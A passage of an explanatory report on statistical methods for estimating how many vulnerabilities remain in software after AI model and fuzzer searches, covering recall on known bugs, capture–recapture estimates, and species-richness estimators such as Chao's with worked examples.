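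To estimate how many severe bugs remain in Firefox, recall has to come from the same search on similar code. Recall figures borrowed from these tests give very different estimates. Mythos Preview found 180 severe bugs in Firefox. The AI Cyber Challenge's 86% recall would imply about 30 more, while Semgrep's 13.9% for Mythos would imply more than 1,100. The first figure pools seven older systems, and the second comes from a different kind of bug in a different kind of program.

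Testing a search on historical bugs can also reveal blind spots that repeating the search would not. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that first uses a set of rules to flag suspicious code and then has a language model judge each candidate. Its developers ran it on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, in which other people later found 21 vulnerabilities. The rules flagged only five of the 21, so the model could not have found more than 24% of them, however good it was or however many times it ran.

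### Bugs that another model found

Stronger models are a newer source of known bugs. After Anthropic publicised some of the bugs Mythos Preview had found, other people quickly began testing whether cheaper models could find them too.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, took nine of these bugs, restored the code from before each fix, and gave each model the faulty file with no hint about what to look for. The best score was four out of nine, shared by GPT-5.5, MiMo and a version of Gemma 4, a small open model. Gemma had some extra attempts because its server kept crashing, while the others had one run per bug. The 95% confidence interval for a score of four out of nine is 19% to 73%, so the test can't distinguish a weak searcher from a fairly strong one. The blogger acknowledged this and planned to repeat the test with several attempts per bug.

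The blogger argued that giving the model the right file doesn't count as a hint, because auditors normally go through a project file by file. That is fair for a harness that gives every file its own run, as Anthropic's did for the files it reached, but not for a search that runs out of budget partway through its list of files. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests models on published vulnerabilities that AI systems discovered, also supplies the relevant files and states that it doesn't measure recall over a whole repository.

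The choice of bugs biases the score in opposite directions. Before including a bug, the blogger checked that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognise it when pointed at it. That excluded any bug too subtle for Opus 4.7, which raises the other models' scores. But Anthropic presumably publicised its more impressive finds, and a model that finds four out of nine of those may find a larger share of ordinary bugs.

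The set can't show how many bugs Mythos missed. Mythos found all nine by definition, so its recall on the set would be 100% however many others it had missed. Any list of one model's finds has this limit, though it can help to measure other searchers.

Other small tests of the same kind gave similar results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six target bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, again with the file supplied. GPT-5.5 also found another bug that was not the target of its task. Strict scoring doesn't count that bug, though it would have been useful to the maintainers.

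These tests are also very sensitive to the setup. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly missed the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, even when given the file. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, the same model found the bug in three runs out of three. If changing the harness can make this much difference, a recall figure measured with one harness is a poor guide to recall with another.

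### Why recall on known bugs is usually too high

Leakage, hints and easy planted bugs all inflate measured recall. Researchers can reduce each of these effects with enough care, but the deeper problem with historical bugs is that somebody has already found them.

Imagine a program with 100 vulnerabilities, 50 easy and 50 hard. Earlier finders have an 80% chance of catching each easy one and a 10% chance of catching each hard one, and the maintainers fix whatever they catch. A new AI search has a 90% chance on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones. The researchers measure its recall on old code with the fixed bugs restored, and then run it on the current code. On average they would see this:

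| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found and fixed by earlier finders | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Of those, found by the new search in old code | 36 | 0.5 | 36.5 (81%) |
| Still in the current code | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Of those, found by the new search | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 (25%) |

The researchers would divide 13.5 by 0.81 and conclude that the current code had held about 17 vulnerabilities, with three left to find. It had actually held 55, and more than 40 are left. Everyone did their job properly and no model had seen the answers, but the estimate is too low because the restored bugs are mostly easy to find and the remaining ones are mostly hard.

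The size of the error has a simple formula. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that earlier finders caught vulnerability *i*, and *pᵢ* the chance that the new search finds it. Then, in a large program,

*recall on known bugs ≈ average p + covariance(p, q) ÷ average q*

*recall on the rest ≈ average p − covariance(p, q) ÷ (1 − average q)*

The covariance measures how much the same bugs tend to be easy for both kinds of searcher. In the example it is 0.14, the average *p* is 0.50 and the average *q* is 0.45, which gives 81% and 25%. If their strengths were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the known bugs would be a fair sample. If the model were good at what earlier finders were bad at, the covariance would be negative and recall on known bugs would be an underestimate. AI models do find some bugs that fuzzers can't trigger, but obvious mistakes are easy for fuzzers, people and models, so a positive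 covariance seems much more likely.

Firefox shows roughly how large the error can be. Suppose Opus 4.6's recall on old Firefox vulnerabilities, which Anthropic described only as high, was 80%. Dividing its 14 new high-severity finds by that recall gives a total of about 18, with about four left to find. Mozilla's later search found 180 more, but it used a stronger model and wasn't limited to the files Opus 4.6 had covered, so most of them may not count as misses. But if the first search could have found even a tenth of them, the estimate of four would have left out most of the vulnerabilities it missed.

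Shi and colleagues think researchers should stop measuring recall against a fixed list, since nobody can know the full set of vulnerabilities. In their benchmark, a model must construct an input that makes a real program take a particular branch in its code. Success can be checked objectively without a list of bugs. The best model they tested succeeded on 55% of the tasks when it had feedback on how close it was. But reaching a piece of code is only part of finding a bug in it. Fuzzers ran FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without finding the bug. The benchmark gives a cleaner measure of one skill, but it can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain.

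Recall can be measured on known bugs, as long as the share missed is read as a floor for the share missed among unknown bugs. If a search misses a fifth of the bugs that earlier finders caught, it very probably misses more than a fifth of the ones they didn't. The floor is more informative when the known bugs are recent, severe and hard to find, and became public only after the model's training data ends. Recall is also worth measuring separately for each type of bug, because a single average would hide the difference between, for example, 90% recall on memory errors and 15% on access-control flaws.

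## Estimating the total from the overlap between two searches

Researchers can also run two searches on the same code and compare what they find. If the second search finds most of the first one's bugs again, the two searches together have probably found most of the bugs in the code. If it finds almost none of them, each search has probably found only a small share of the total.

Biologists count animals this way, using a method called *capture–recapture*. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used the method since at least 1992 to estimate how many faults a team of reviewers missed.

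### The Lincoln–Petersen estimate

Let *N* be the findable total. Search A finds *n₁* vulnerabilities, search B finds *n₂*, and *m* are on both lists. B's recall on A's list is *m ÷ n₁*. If B finds the bugs that A missed as readily as the ones A found, its recall on the whole program should be about the same:

*m ÷ n₁ ≈ n₂ ÷ N*

Rearranging this gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, named after two biologists:

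*N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

For example, if A finds 60 bugs, B finds 50 and they share 30, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The searches found 80 distinct bugs, so about 20 remain. A little algebra gives the number remaining directly:

*found by neither ≈ found only by A × found only by B ÷ found by both*

Here that is 30 × 20 ÷ 30 = 20.

The formula works badly when the overlap is small. It is undefined when the searches share nothing, and in small samples it tends to be too high. In 1951 Douglas Chapman published a version that corrects for this:

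*N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1*

If two searches find ten bugs each, Chapman's estimate of the total is 120 when they share none, about 60 when they share one, and 39 when they share two. A single shared bug can therefore halve the estimate. In the larger example, Chapman's estimate is 99, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 115, so the number remaining could be anywhere from 4 to 35.

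Nobody knows the true number of vulnerabilities in a real program, so it's hard to check such intervals on bug searches. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) checked them on a problem where the true count was available, which was counting the AI agent actions that incomplete logs had missed. In 277 runs of a few hundred actions each, Chapman's estimate had a median error of four actions, and its 95% interval contained the true count in 250 runs (90%). That is fairly good, but the two records in that test failed for different reasons. One missed actions during outages, and the other missed actions that the agent later overwrote.

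### What the estimate assumes

The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- **An unchanged population.** Both searches examine the same code, containing the same bugs.
- **Independent searches.** Whether A finds a bug has no effect on whether B finds it.
- **Equal detectability.** A given search has the same chance of finding every bug. Strictly, only one of the two searches has to meet this condition.
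- **Correct matching.** Researchers can tell when two reports describe the same bug.

The two Firefox searches show what happens without the first assumption. Opus 4.6 found 14 severe bugs on Mozilla's scale, and Mythos Preview later found 180. Mozilla had fixed most of the 14 before the second search, so the two lists could hardly overlap, however few bugs were left. Using an overlap of zero would give a Chapman estimate of 15 × 181 − 1 = 2,714 severe bugs, which is meaningless. To get a usable estimate, Mozilla would have to run Mythos Preview on the version of Firefox that Opus 4.6 searched and count only bugs in the files that both models covered.

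### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

Google has used two very different tools side by side to search for bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and BigSleep is an AI system that reads code and writes test cases. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, compares their results from April to September 2026.

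Both systems look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day and reviews the latest changes. Both send their findings through ClusterFuzz, a system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's issue tracker.

| | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classified as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
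| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Whether BigSleep or Fuzzilli had more reports depends on which reports are counted. BigSleep filed more overall, but many of its early ones were about configuration problems with little effect on security. One concerned a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that didn't yet work properly. Fuzzilli had far more reports classified as vulnerabilities, but many of those were duplicates or described intended behaviour. Groß called a report *actionable* if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. BigSleep had slightly more actionable reports.

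Groß found a 25% overlap in the specific bugs reported, but warned that this way of comparing the tools tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. Groß concluded that, on either figure, a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities could be found only by fuzzing or only by a language model.

An overlap of 25% could mean that the shared bugs are a quarter of all the distinct bugs or a quarter of the shorter list, and the two readings give very different totals. The table uses Chapman's formula, and its last two rows show what would follow if the overlap between the six-month lists were really 60%.

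| Overlap | Shared bugs | Distinct bugs found | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all distinct bugs | 16 | 66 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% of the shorter list | 9 | 73 | 174 | 101 |
| 60% of all distinct bugs | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% of the shorter list | 22 | 60 | 75 | 15 |

So two searches that find 37 and 45 vulnerabilities could leave three undiscovered, or a hundred. Chance widens the range further. If both searches found 16 of the same vulnerabilities, the 95% interval for the total is about 74 to 130, and if they shared nine, it is about 95 to 252.

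The 60% rows are only illustrations, because the experiments behind that figure covered a longer period and tested what the tools could find in theory. The tools may miss some of those bugs in their daily runs.

The 25% rows may also be too high. If Fuzzilli finds a bug within hours and an engineer fixes it the same day, BigSleep may never run on the faulty code. The definition of an actionable report could hide more of the overlap, because the filter drops any report marked as a duplicate, which can include one tool's report of a bug that the other has already reported.

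More importantly, these totals exclude V8's old bugs. They estimate how many vulnerabilities findable by tools like these were added by developers in six months. That helps estimate the inflow of new vulnerabilities, but the table would be the same whether code from 2015 contained ten latent vulnerabilities or a thousand.

### Searches that favour the same bugs

Spring's objection that two fuzzing campaigns on the same program aren't statistically independent applies to AI searches too. But we can work out whether this makes the estimate too high or too low.

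Let *pᵢ* be the chance that search A finds vulnerability *i*, and *qᵢ* the chance that search B does. On average A finds the sum of the *pᵢ* and B finds the sum of the *qᵢ*. If neither search influences the other, they share the sum of the products *pᵢqᵢ*. Putting these into the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives

*estimated total ≈ N ÷ (1 + covariance(p, q) ÷ (average p × average q))*

When the same bugs are easy for both searches, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard vulnerabilities, the two searches find 45 and 50 bugs and share 36.5 on average, so the estimated total is 62 instead of the true 100.

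The method instead overestimates the total when the searches have complementary strengths. Suppose a program has 50 memory errors and 50 logic errors. A fuzzer finds 80% of the memory errors and 10% of the logic errors, and an AI model does the reverse. Each finds 45 bugs and they share only eight, so the estimated total is 253, more than twice the actual number. Teams can cause this problem by telling the second search to skip files that the first one covered, or to look for different kinds of bugs. They will find more bugs but make the estimate useless.

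The estimate from Fuzzilli and BigSleep probably contains both errors. Some bugs are easy for both tools to find, which makes the estimate too low, and others are nearly impossible for one of them to find, which makes it too high, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

An *odds ratio* gives a simple way to show how much this matters. It compares the odds that B finds a bug that A found with the odds that B finds a bug that A missed. If the searches are independent, the ratio is 1. In general,

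*found by neither ≈ odds ratio × found only by A × found only by B ÷ found by both*

The ratio is about 13 in the example with easy and hard bugs and about 0.1 in the example with complementary tools. For V8, a ratio of 3 would raise the estimate of remaining bugs in the table's first row from 36 to about 110.

Researchers can't determine the odds ratio from the overlap data. As Theodoro points out, any estimate of the total needs an assumption that they can't test with the data. It's more honest to report the range of totals given by a plausible range of ratios than a single total that assumes a ratio of 1.

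Theodoro's experiment also shows that strong dependence can make the estimate badly wrong. When the estimate used two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Two AI searches that miss the same vulnerabilities would cause the same problem, because their findings would overlap heavily and make the search look nearly complete.

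Running the same model twice is an extreme case. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that scans its own code with AI, warns that a single model tends to look at code the same way each time. Repeated runs need different statistics. For capture–recapture, two models from different companies are better, and a model paired with a fuzzer or a human reviewer may be better still.

### Deciding which finds match

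Spring's other objection is that it isn't obvious when two crashes come from the same vulnerability. For example, on 11 May ClusterFuzz filed a V8 bug found by Fuzzilli, then closed the report later that day because the test case had stopped working. Groß thinks the bug was most likely a duplicate of another that an engineer had just fixed. ClusterFuzz hadn't matched the two because the crashes had slightly different *call stacks*, the lists of functions that were running when the program crashed.

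*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 48 reports of ten known defects in the core of Windows, most of them from different AI models. Grouping the reports by call stack gave 20 apparent bugs. In 15 of the 38 reports from models other than GPT-6 Sol, the call stack differed from the one in GPT-6 Sol's report of the same defect.

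If researchers matched the results of two searches by call stack and missed matches at that rate, they would lose 39% of the overlap. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate would then be about 65% too high, so a program with 100 vulnerabilities would appear to have about 165.

The one-fix rule works better. Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol apply it by reading the explanation and crash records in each report, and the model grouped all 48 reports correctly. That only partly answers Spring, because the test didn't include different bugs with similar crashes. Human reviewers later reversed 7 of the model's 70 merges in one experiment. Wrong merges can make the overlap look too large and the estimated total too small.

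False positives also inflate the estimate. Two searches are unlikely to produce the same false report, so false reports lengthen both lists without adding much to the overlap. If a quarter of the reports on each list were false and none of those matched, each list would be a third too long and the estimated total would be 78% too high.

As with recall, both lists should have gone through the same checks. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, complain that public debate uses "bug" for everything from a model's unchecked suspicion to a vulnerability that the maintainers have accepted. Comparing one search's suspicions with another's accepted vulnerabilities would hide real matches, because some vulnerabilities that both searches found would be missing from the second list only because maintainers had not accepted them.

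### Using more than two searches

A third search provides a check on the other two. Echo, a security company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 once each on three popular open-source libraries, using the same harness. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that the models produced 121 distinct findings. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

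These figures allow a rough estimate of the total. The three lists had 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 = 143 entries, and the three pairs of lists had 20 + 3 = 23 matches between them. If the searches were independent and every bug equally easy to find, the total would be at most 143² ÷ 3 ÷ 23 ≈ 296, which assumes that each model found the same number of bugs. If one model had found two thirds of the entries, the total would be closer to 220.

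Under the same assumptions, about one bug should have appeared on all three lists, and one did. If the libraries had contained a large group of very easy bugs, more should have appeared on all three. This is useful evidence against such a group, but one bug is far too few to rule it out.

Some findings were also false positives. When Echo tried to exploit the 55 that the models had rated high or critical, 13 didn't work at all. The estimated total covers vulnerabilities of every severity, and only 31 findings kept a high or critical rating. Still, the low overlap makes it unlikely that one run of one model had found most of the bugs in those libraries.

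Models can miss the same bug for different reasons. In one of the findings, a short malformed input could crash any service that used one of the libraries to build archives. Mythos found the flaw. GLM never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale. Their seven models made 110 findings that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer. For 77 of these findings, another model had inspected the faulty function by the same point in its search but never reported a bug there.

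With three or more lists, statisticians can also fit models that allow any two searches to tend to find the same bugs. These models must still assume that all three searches have no additional tendency to succeed or fail together. Theodoro tested one of them with three logs. When records went missing at random, the 95% interval contained the true count 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the rate of missing records by a fifth for actions that one of the logs couldn't record anyway. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so a user could not have told from the result that anything was wrong.

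As with recall, it also helps to estimate each type of bug separately. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's findings with those of a rule-based code scanner. The model found all of the scanner's database-injection bugs, half of the bugs that let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder, and 8% of the missing resource limits. It found none of the scanner's bugs of several other types.

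Estimating each group separately removes the error in the example with 50 easy and 50 hard vulnerabilities. The easy group gives 40 × 45 ÷ 36 = 50, and the hard group gives 5 × 5 ÷ 0.5 = 50, for the correct total of 100. But real bugs aren't labeled easy or hard, and a bug's type is only a rough guide to its difficulty. The hard group also has the least data. In practice, two searches that found five hard bugs each would most likely share none, and Chapman's estimate for that group would then be 35 instead of 50.

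### A test on Windows

Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough test of an overlap estimate, because Microsoft's fixes provide a partial list of the defects that were present. They gave AI models twelve components of Windows as it stood in December 2025, with no source code and no hints. In one experiment, seven models found 70 distinct defects that still crashed the September 2026 version. In another, GPT-6 Sol worked alone with various code-analysis tools and found 125. Together the two experiments found 146 distinct defects, so 49 turned up in both.

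Chapman's formula gives a total of 178 defects, with 32 left to find. But the experiments were far from independent. The second reused some of GPT-6 Sol's runs from the first, where GPT-6 Sol had found more bugs than any other model. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Microsoft's fixes are a more independent list than the second AI experiment's findings. Kim and colleagues compared successive versions of Windows and identified 228 vulnerabilities that were present in December and that Microsoft fixed between January and September. The seven-model experiment had found only 58 of them, or 25%. Its overlap with the second experiment suggests a recall of 39% (49 out of 125). If 25% is more accurate, the total is about 275 and 129 defects are left, four times as many as the overlap between the two AI experiments implied.

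The 25% may be somewhat too low, since only bugs that crash the system counted as found, and Microsoft may have fixed some that don't. The comparison still suggests that an estimate from the overlap between two searches using the same model can greatly understate how many bugs both missed.

The overlap with Microsoft's fixes also depended heavily on severity. Kim and colleagues classified 64 of the models' findings as allowing an attacker to run code remotely or gain extra privileges. By September, Microsoft had repaired the reported defect in 48 of these (75%), but in only 10 of the 70 findings (14%) that could only crash the system. These figures count a bug once for each model that found it, so they aren't exact. Even so, a single estimate for all severities would overstate the number of severe bugs left in Windows and understate the number of minor ones.

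### Rediscovery and duplicate reports

Security researchers were interested in overlap long before AI searches, because a government that keeps a vulnerability secret risks an enemy finding it too. A 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, estimated that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined public bug records the same year and thought rediscovery was considerably more common.

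A rediscovery rate is the share of one party's list of vulnerabilities that everyone else finds, so it measures everyone else's recall. If outsiders find 100 vulnerabilities in a program in a year and those include 5.7% of a secret stockpile, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 100 ÷ 0.057, or about 1,750. That is probably too high, because anyone building a stockpile would prefer bugs that other people are unlikely to find. The rate also reflects what people could find with the tools they had at the time.

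Duplicate bug reports became common in 2026. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the new reports are correct and that the list now gets duplicates every day, which had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the kernel's documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

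Duplicates would have become far more common even if the number of bugs hadn't changed, because the number of possible pairs of reports grows with the square of the number of reports. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the kernel is running out of bugs that AI can find. A month's reports form about 55 pairs at the old rate of two or three a week, and about 25,000 at the new rate of five to ten a day. If the kernel had 5,000 equally findable vulnerabilities, the old rate would produce one duplicate within the same month about every eight years, and the new rate would produce five a month.

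The kernel is getting more than that. One duplicate a day would imply a pool of only about 840 vulnerabilities if every report were an independent draw from it. The reports are not independent, because many people run the same models on the same files and find the same easy bugs first. The pool is therefore larger than 840, possibly many times larger.

Duplicates on the kernel's list are more informative because the list is private. As Tom's Hardware explains, people who report a bug there can't see what others have submitted, so they neither copy earlier reports nor avoid repeating them. If maintainers recorded which model and harness produced each report, they could compare duplicates between different models with duplicates from the same model. Frequent duplicates between unrelated models would be much better evidence that few findable bugs remain.

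## Estimating the total from how often one search repeats its findings

A team with only one searcher can run it over the same code many times and count how many runs find each bug. If nearly every bug turns up in many runs, the searcher has probably found most of what it can find. If most bugs turn up in only one run, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

Ecologists estimate the number of species this way. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest. The researchers sorted these into 6,144 species and must have missed some. The common species give almost no information about how many they missed, because any sample would include common species. The species caught only once or twice are much more useful, since the missed ones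 are probably rarer still.

### Treating program behaviour as species

In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied the ecologists' formulas to fuzzing. Each input the fuzzer generates is like one insect. Its *species* is some aspect of how the program behaves when run on that input, such as which path the program takes through its code or where it crashes.

Suppose the fuzzer has generated *n* inputs. Let *f₁* be the number of species seen exactly once and *f₂* the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate is

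*chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁ ÷ n*

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes. It works because any of the *n* inputs could just as well have come last. An input in that position would have been a discovery only if no other input belonged to its species, and exactly *f₁* of the inputs meet that condition.

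The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the number of species that nobody has seen yet:

*unseen species ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), approximately*

If *f₂* is zero, the bound is *f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ 2*. When all species are equally common, the ratio of unseen to once-seen species is about half the ratio of once-seen to twice-seen species, and rearranging this gives the general formula. In real populations some species are rarer than others, and the unseen ones tend to be the rarest, so the true number is usually higher than the formula gives.

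To forecast how many new species *m* more inputs would show, let *f₀* be the estimated number of unseen species:

*new species ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ ÷ (n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]*

The fraction is roughly the chance that one input shows a particular unseen species, because the formula divides the Good–Turing chance evenly among all unseen species. Ecologists usually don't forecast beyond twice the original sample size.

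Böhme demonstrated the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, using a popular fuzzer called AFL. Each species was a path through the code.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
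| Estimated unseen paths | 1,427 | 107 |
| Estimated share found | 78% | 98% |

The fuzzer kept running for a week and found 5,392 paths. The estimated total after 12 hours, about 6,370, now looks too high. The estimate after 24 hours was too low, because it assumed 107 paths were still missing when there were at least 300.

None of the inputs crashed the program. A crash would have been a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it shows anything new, about 1 in 1.3 million. The fuzzer was generating about 60 million inputs every 12 hours, so this bound alone doesn't rule out dozens of crashes in the next 12 hours.

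### Repeated AI runs over one codebase

In an AI search the natural unit is a complete run, which may find several bugs or none. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) gives the version of Chao's formula that suits this kind of data. It uses the same formula, with *f₁* and *f₂* counting the bugs found in exactly one run and exactly two runs, but multiplies the result by *(n − 1) ÷ n*, where *n* is the number of runs. This factor makes little difference unless there are very few runs.

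Here is an example with invented numbers. A team runs the same model 20 times over a codebase and finds 40 distinct severe bugs. Eighteen of them turned up in one run only, eight in exactly two, and the other 14 in three or more. Then

*unseen bugs ≥ 18² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 20*

The total is at least about 60, so the team has found at most about two thirds of the severe bugs that this search could find. Good–Turing gives 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 new severe bugs in the next run, and the forecasting formula gives about 12 in the next 20 runs.

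The estimate of 20 is very rough. The usual 95% interval runs from about 7 to 63, so the share found could be anywhere from 39% to 86%, even if the method is sound. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to missed duplicates. If two of the 18 bugs seen only once are really the same bug, then 16 bugs were seen once and nine were seen twice, and the estimate falls from 20 to 14. False positives inflate it too. If four of the 18 were false, the right estimate would be 12.

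As when comparing two searches, the team must do every run on the same version of the code, without the model having access to what earlier runs found.

Each run must also be a complete pass over all the files in scope, and the team needs several runs. Harnesses like Anthropic's assign each file to a separate copy of the model, so a team could mistakenly count each copy as a run. If it used only one copy per file, almost no bug could turn up twice. With 40 bugs all seen once, the formula would give a meaningless estimate of 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 unseen bugs.

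### Whether the finds level off

The example seems to imply that the search would level off at about 60 bugs, but fuzzers often don't level off in the time people can practically run them.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, measured how much more a fuzzer finds when it gets more computing power. They used more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs:

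- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, for six hours each, with four repetitions
- 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, for six hours each, with 20 repetitions
- six larger programs, mostly for 96 hours each, with ten repetitions

They simulated adding machines by rescaling time, treating one machine's results after eight hours as those of eight machines after one hour. This assumes that machines share their progress instantly, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

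Each doubling of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of the number of machines explained at least 97% of the variation. Finding more bugs in the same time therefore takes exponentially more machines. Adding machines is much more effective at speeding up the search for the same bugs, and 512 machines cut the time to find the known vulnerabilities from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute.

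Böhme and Falk explain this by the fact that some bugs are much harder to find than others. A bug that one input in a thousand triggers usually turns up after about a thousand inputs. If equal numbers of bugs are triggered by one input in a thousand, one in two thousand, one in four thousand, and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs exposes another batch of the same size. In their simulation of 1,000 species whose probabilities were spread this way, the number found grew by a steady amount with each doubling. The law fails if all the bugs are equally hard to find.

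This evidence is weaker for vulnerabilities in a single codebase because the fuzzer stopped at the first crash. It could find at most one bug per program, so the straight line shows how difficulty varies between programs. Within single programs, Böhme and Falk measured only how much of the code the fuzzer reached. But *Empirical analysis and modeling of black box mutational fuzzing* (2016) provides similar evidence. It analysed 60,000 fuzzing runs on several Linux programs, which produced 363 distinct bugs, and also found a long tail of bugs with very low chances of discovery.

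Liyanage and colleagues then looked directly for a ceiling on code coverage, the amount of code a fuzzer has reached. They plotted coverage for 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs over a week, a total of more than a century of computing time. They saw no sign of a ceiling for 31 of the programs when they plotted time on a logarithmic scale. All seven estimators they tested, including Chao's, gave false peaks, meaning coverage reached the predicted maximum and then kept rising.

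A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a search finds *b* new bugs each time its total effort grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*), and never levels off. At any point, the expected number of bugs seen once is then about *b* and the number seen twice is about *b ÷ 2*. Chao's formula gives

*b² ÷ (2 × b ÷ 2) = b*

So the formula always estimates *b* unseen bugs, however long the search has been running. The number of bugs found passes the predicted total once the search effort has grown 2.7-fold.

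The invented AI example fits this pattern about as well as it fits a ceiling. With *b* = 18, a search that never levels off should have about 18 bugs seen once and nine seen twice, and the team had 18 and eight. The two possibilities give these forecasts:

| Total runs | Bugs found if the total is 60 | Bugs found if the search never levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 52 | 52 |
| 80 | 59 | 65 |
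| 320 | 60 | 90 |

If the team doubled its budget and found 12 more bugs, that would not show that the estimate of 60 was right, because the forecasts are the same at 40 runs and differ clearly only after several times as many. Short-range forecasts are therefore much more reliable than estimates of the total.

If the ratio of bugs seen once to bugs seen twice stays near two as the runs accumulate, the search shows no sign of levelling off. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a proposal that estimates become reliable once the two counts are equal, which would never happen in a search that never levels off. If all the bugs were equally easy to find, the counts would be equal when the search had found about 86% of them.

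### How well the estimates have done in tests

Böhme's own tests in 2018 were fairly encouraging. He ran a modified AFL on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours per run. For four of the programs, the table gives the average number of paths found and, in brackets, the estimated share found.

| Program | 6 hours | 48 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A JSON parser | 2,612 (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) |
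| FFmpeg | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) |
| OpenSSL | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) |
| libxml2, an XML parser | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) |

The estimates correctly distinguished searches that were nearly finished from those that weren't. The JSON parser had almost nothing left to find after six hours, while libxml2 still had much left after 100. When Böhme extended the libxml2 runs to 800 hours, they reached an average of 10,846 paths.

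But the estimated totals were unstable in the cases where they mattered most. For libxml2, dividing the number of paths found by the estimated share found gives a total of about 8,850 after six hours, 9,900 after 48 and 11,600 after 100. The fuzzer had found about 50% more paths after 100 hours than after six, but the estimated share rose by only nine percentage points. For OpenSSL, the estimated share fell between 48 and 100 hours, even though the fuzzer had found more paths.

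Böhme also reported that the error in the estimated total shrank towards zero over the 100 hours. Nobody knew the true number of paths, so he measured the error against the estimate at 100 hours. The error therefore had to reach zero by then, whether or not the final estimate was right.

The short-range forecasts did better. From 18 hours onwards, forecasts up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the number of paths the fuzzer went on to find. Earlier forecasts sometimes missed sudden jumps. Ten minutes into one run on libjpeg-turbo, the formula predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

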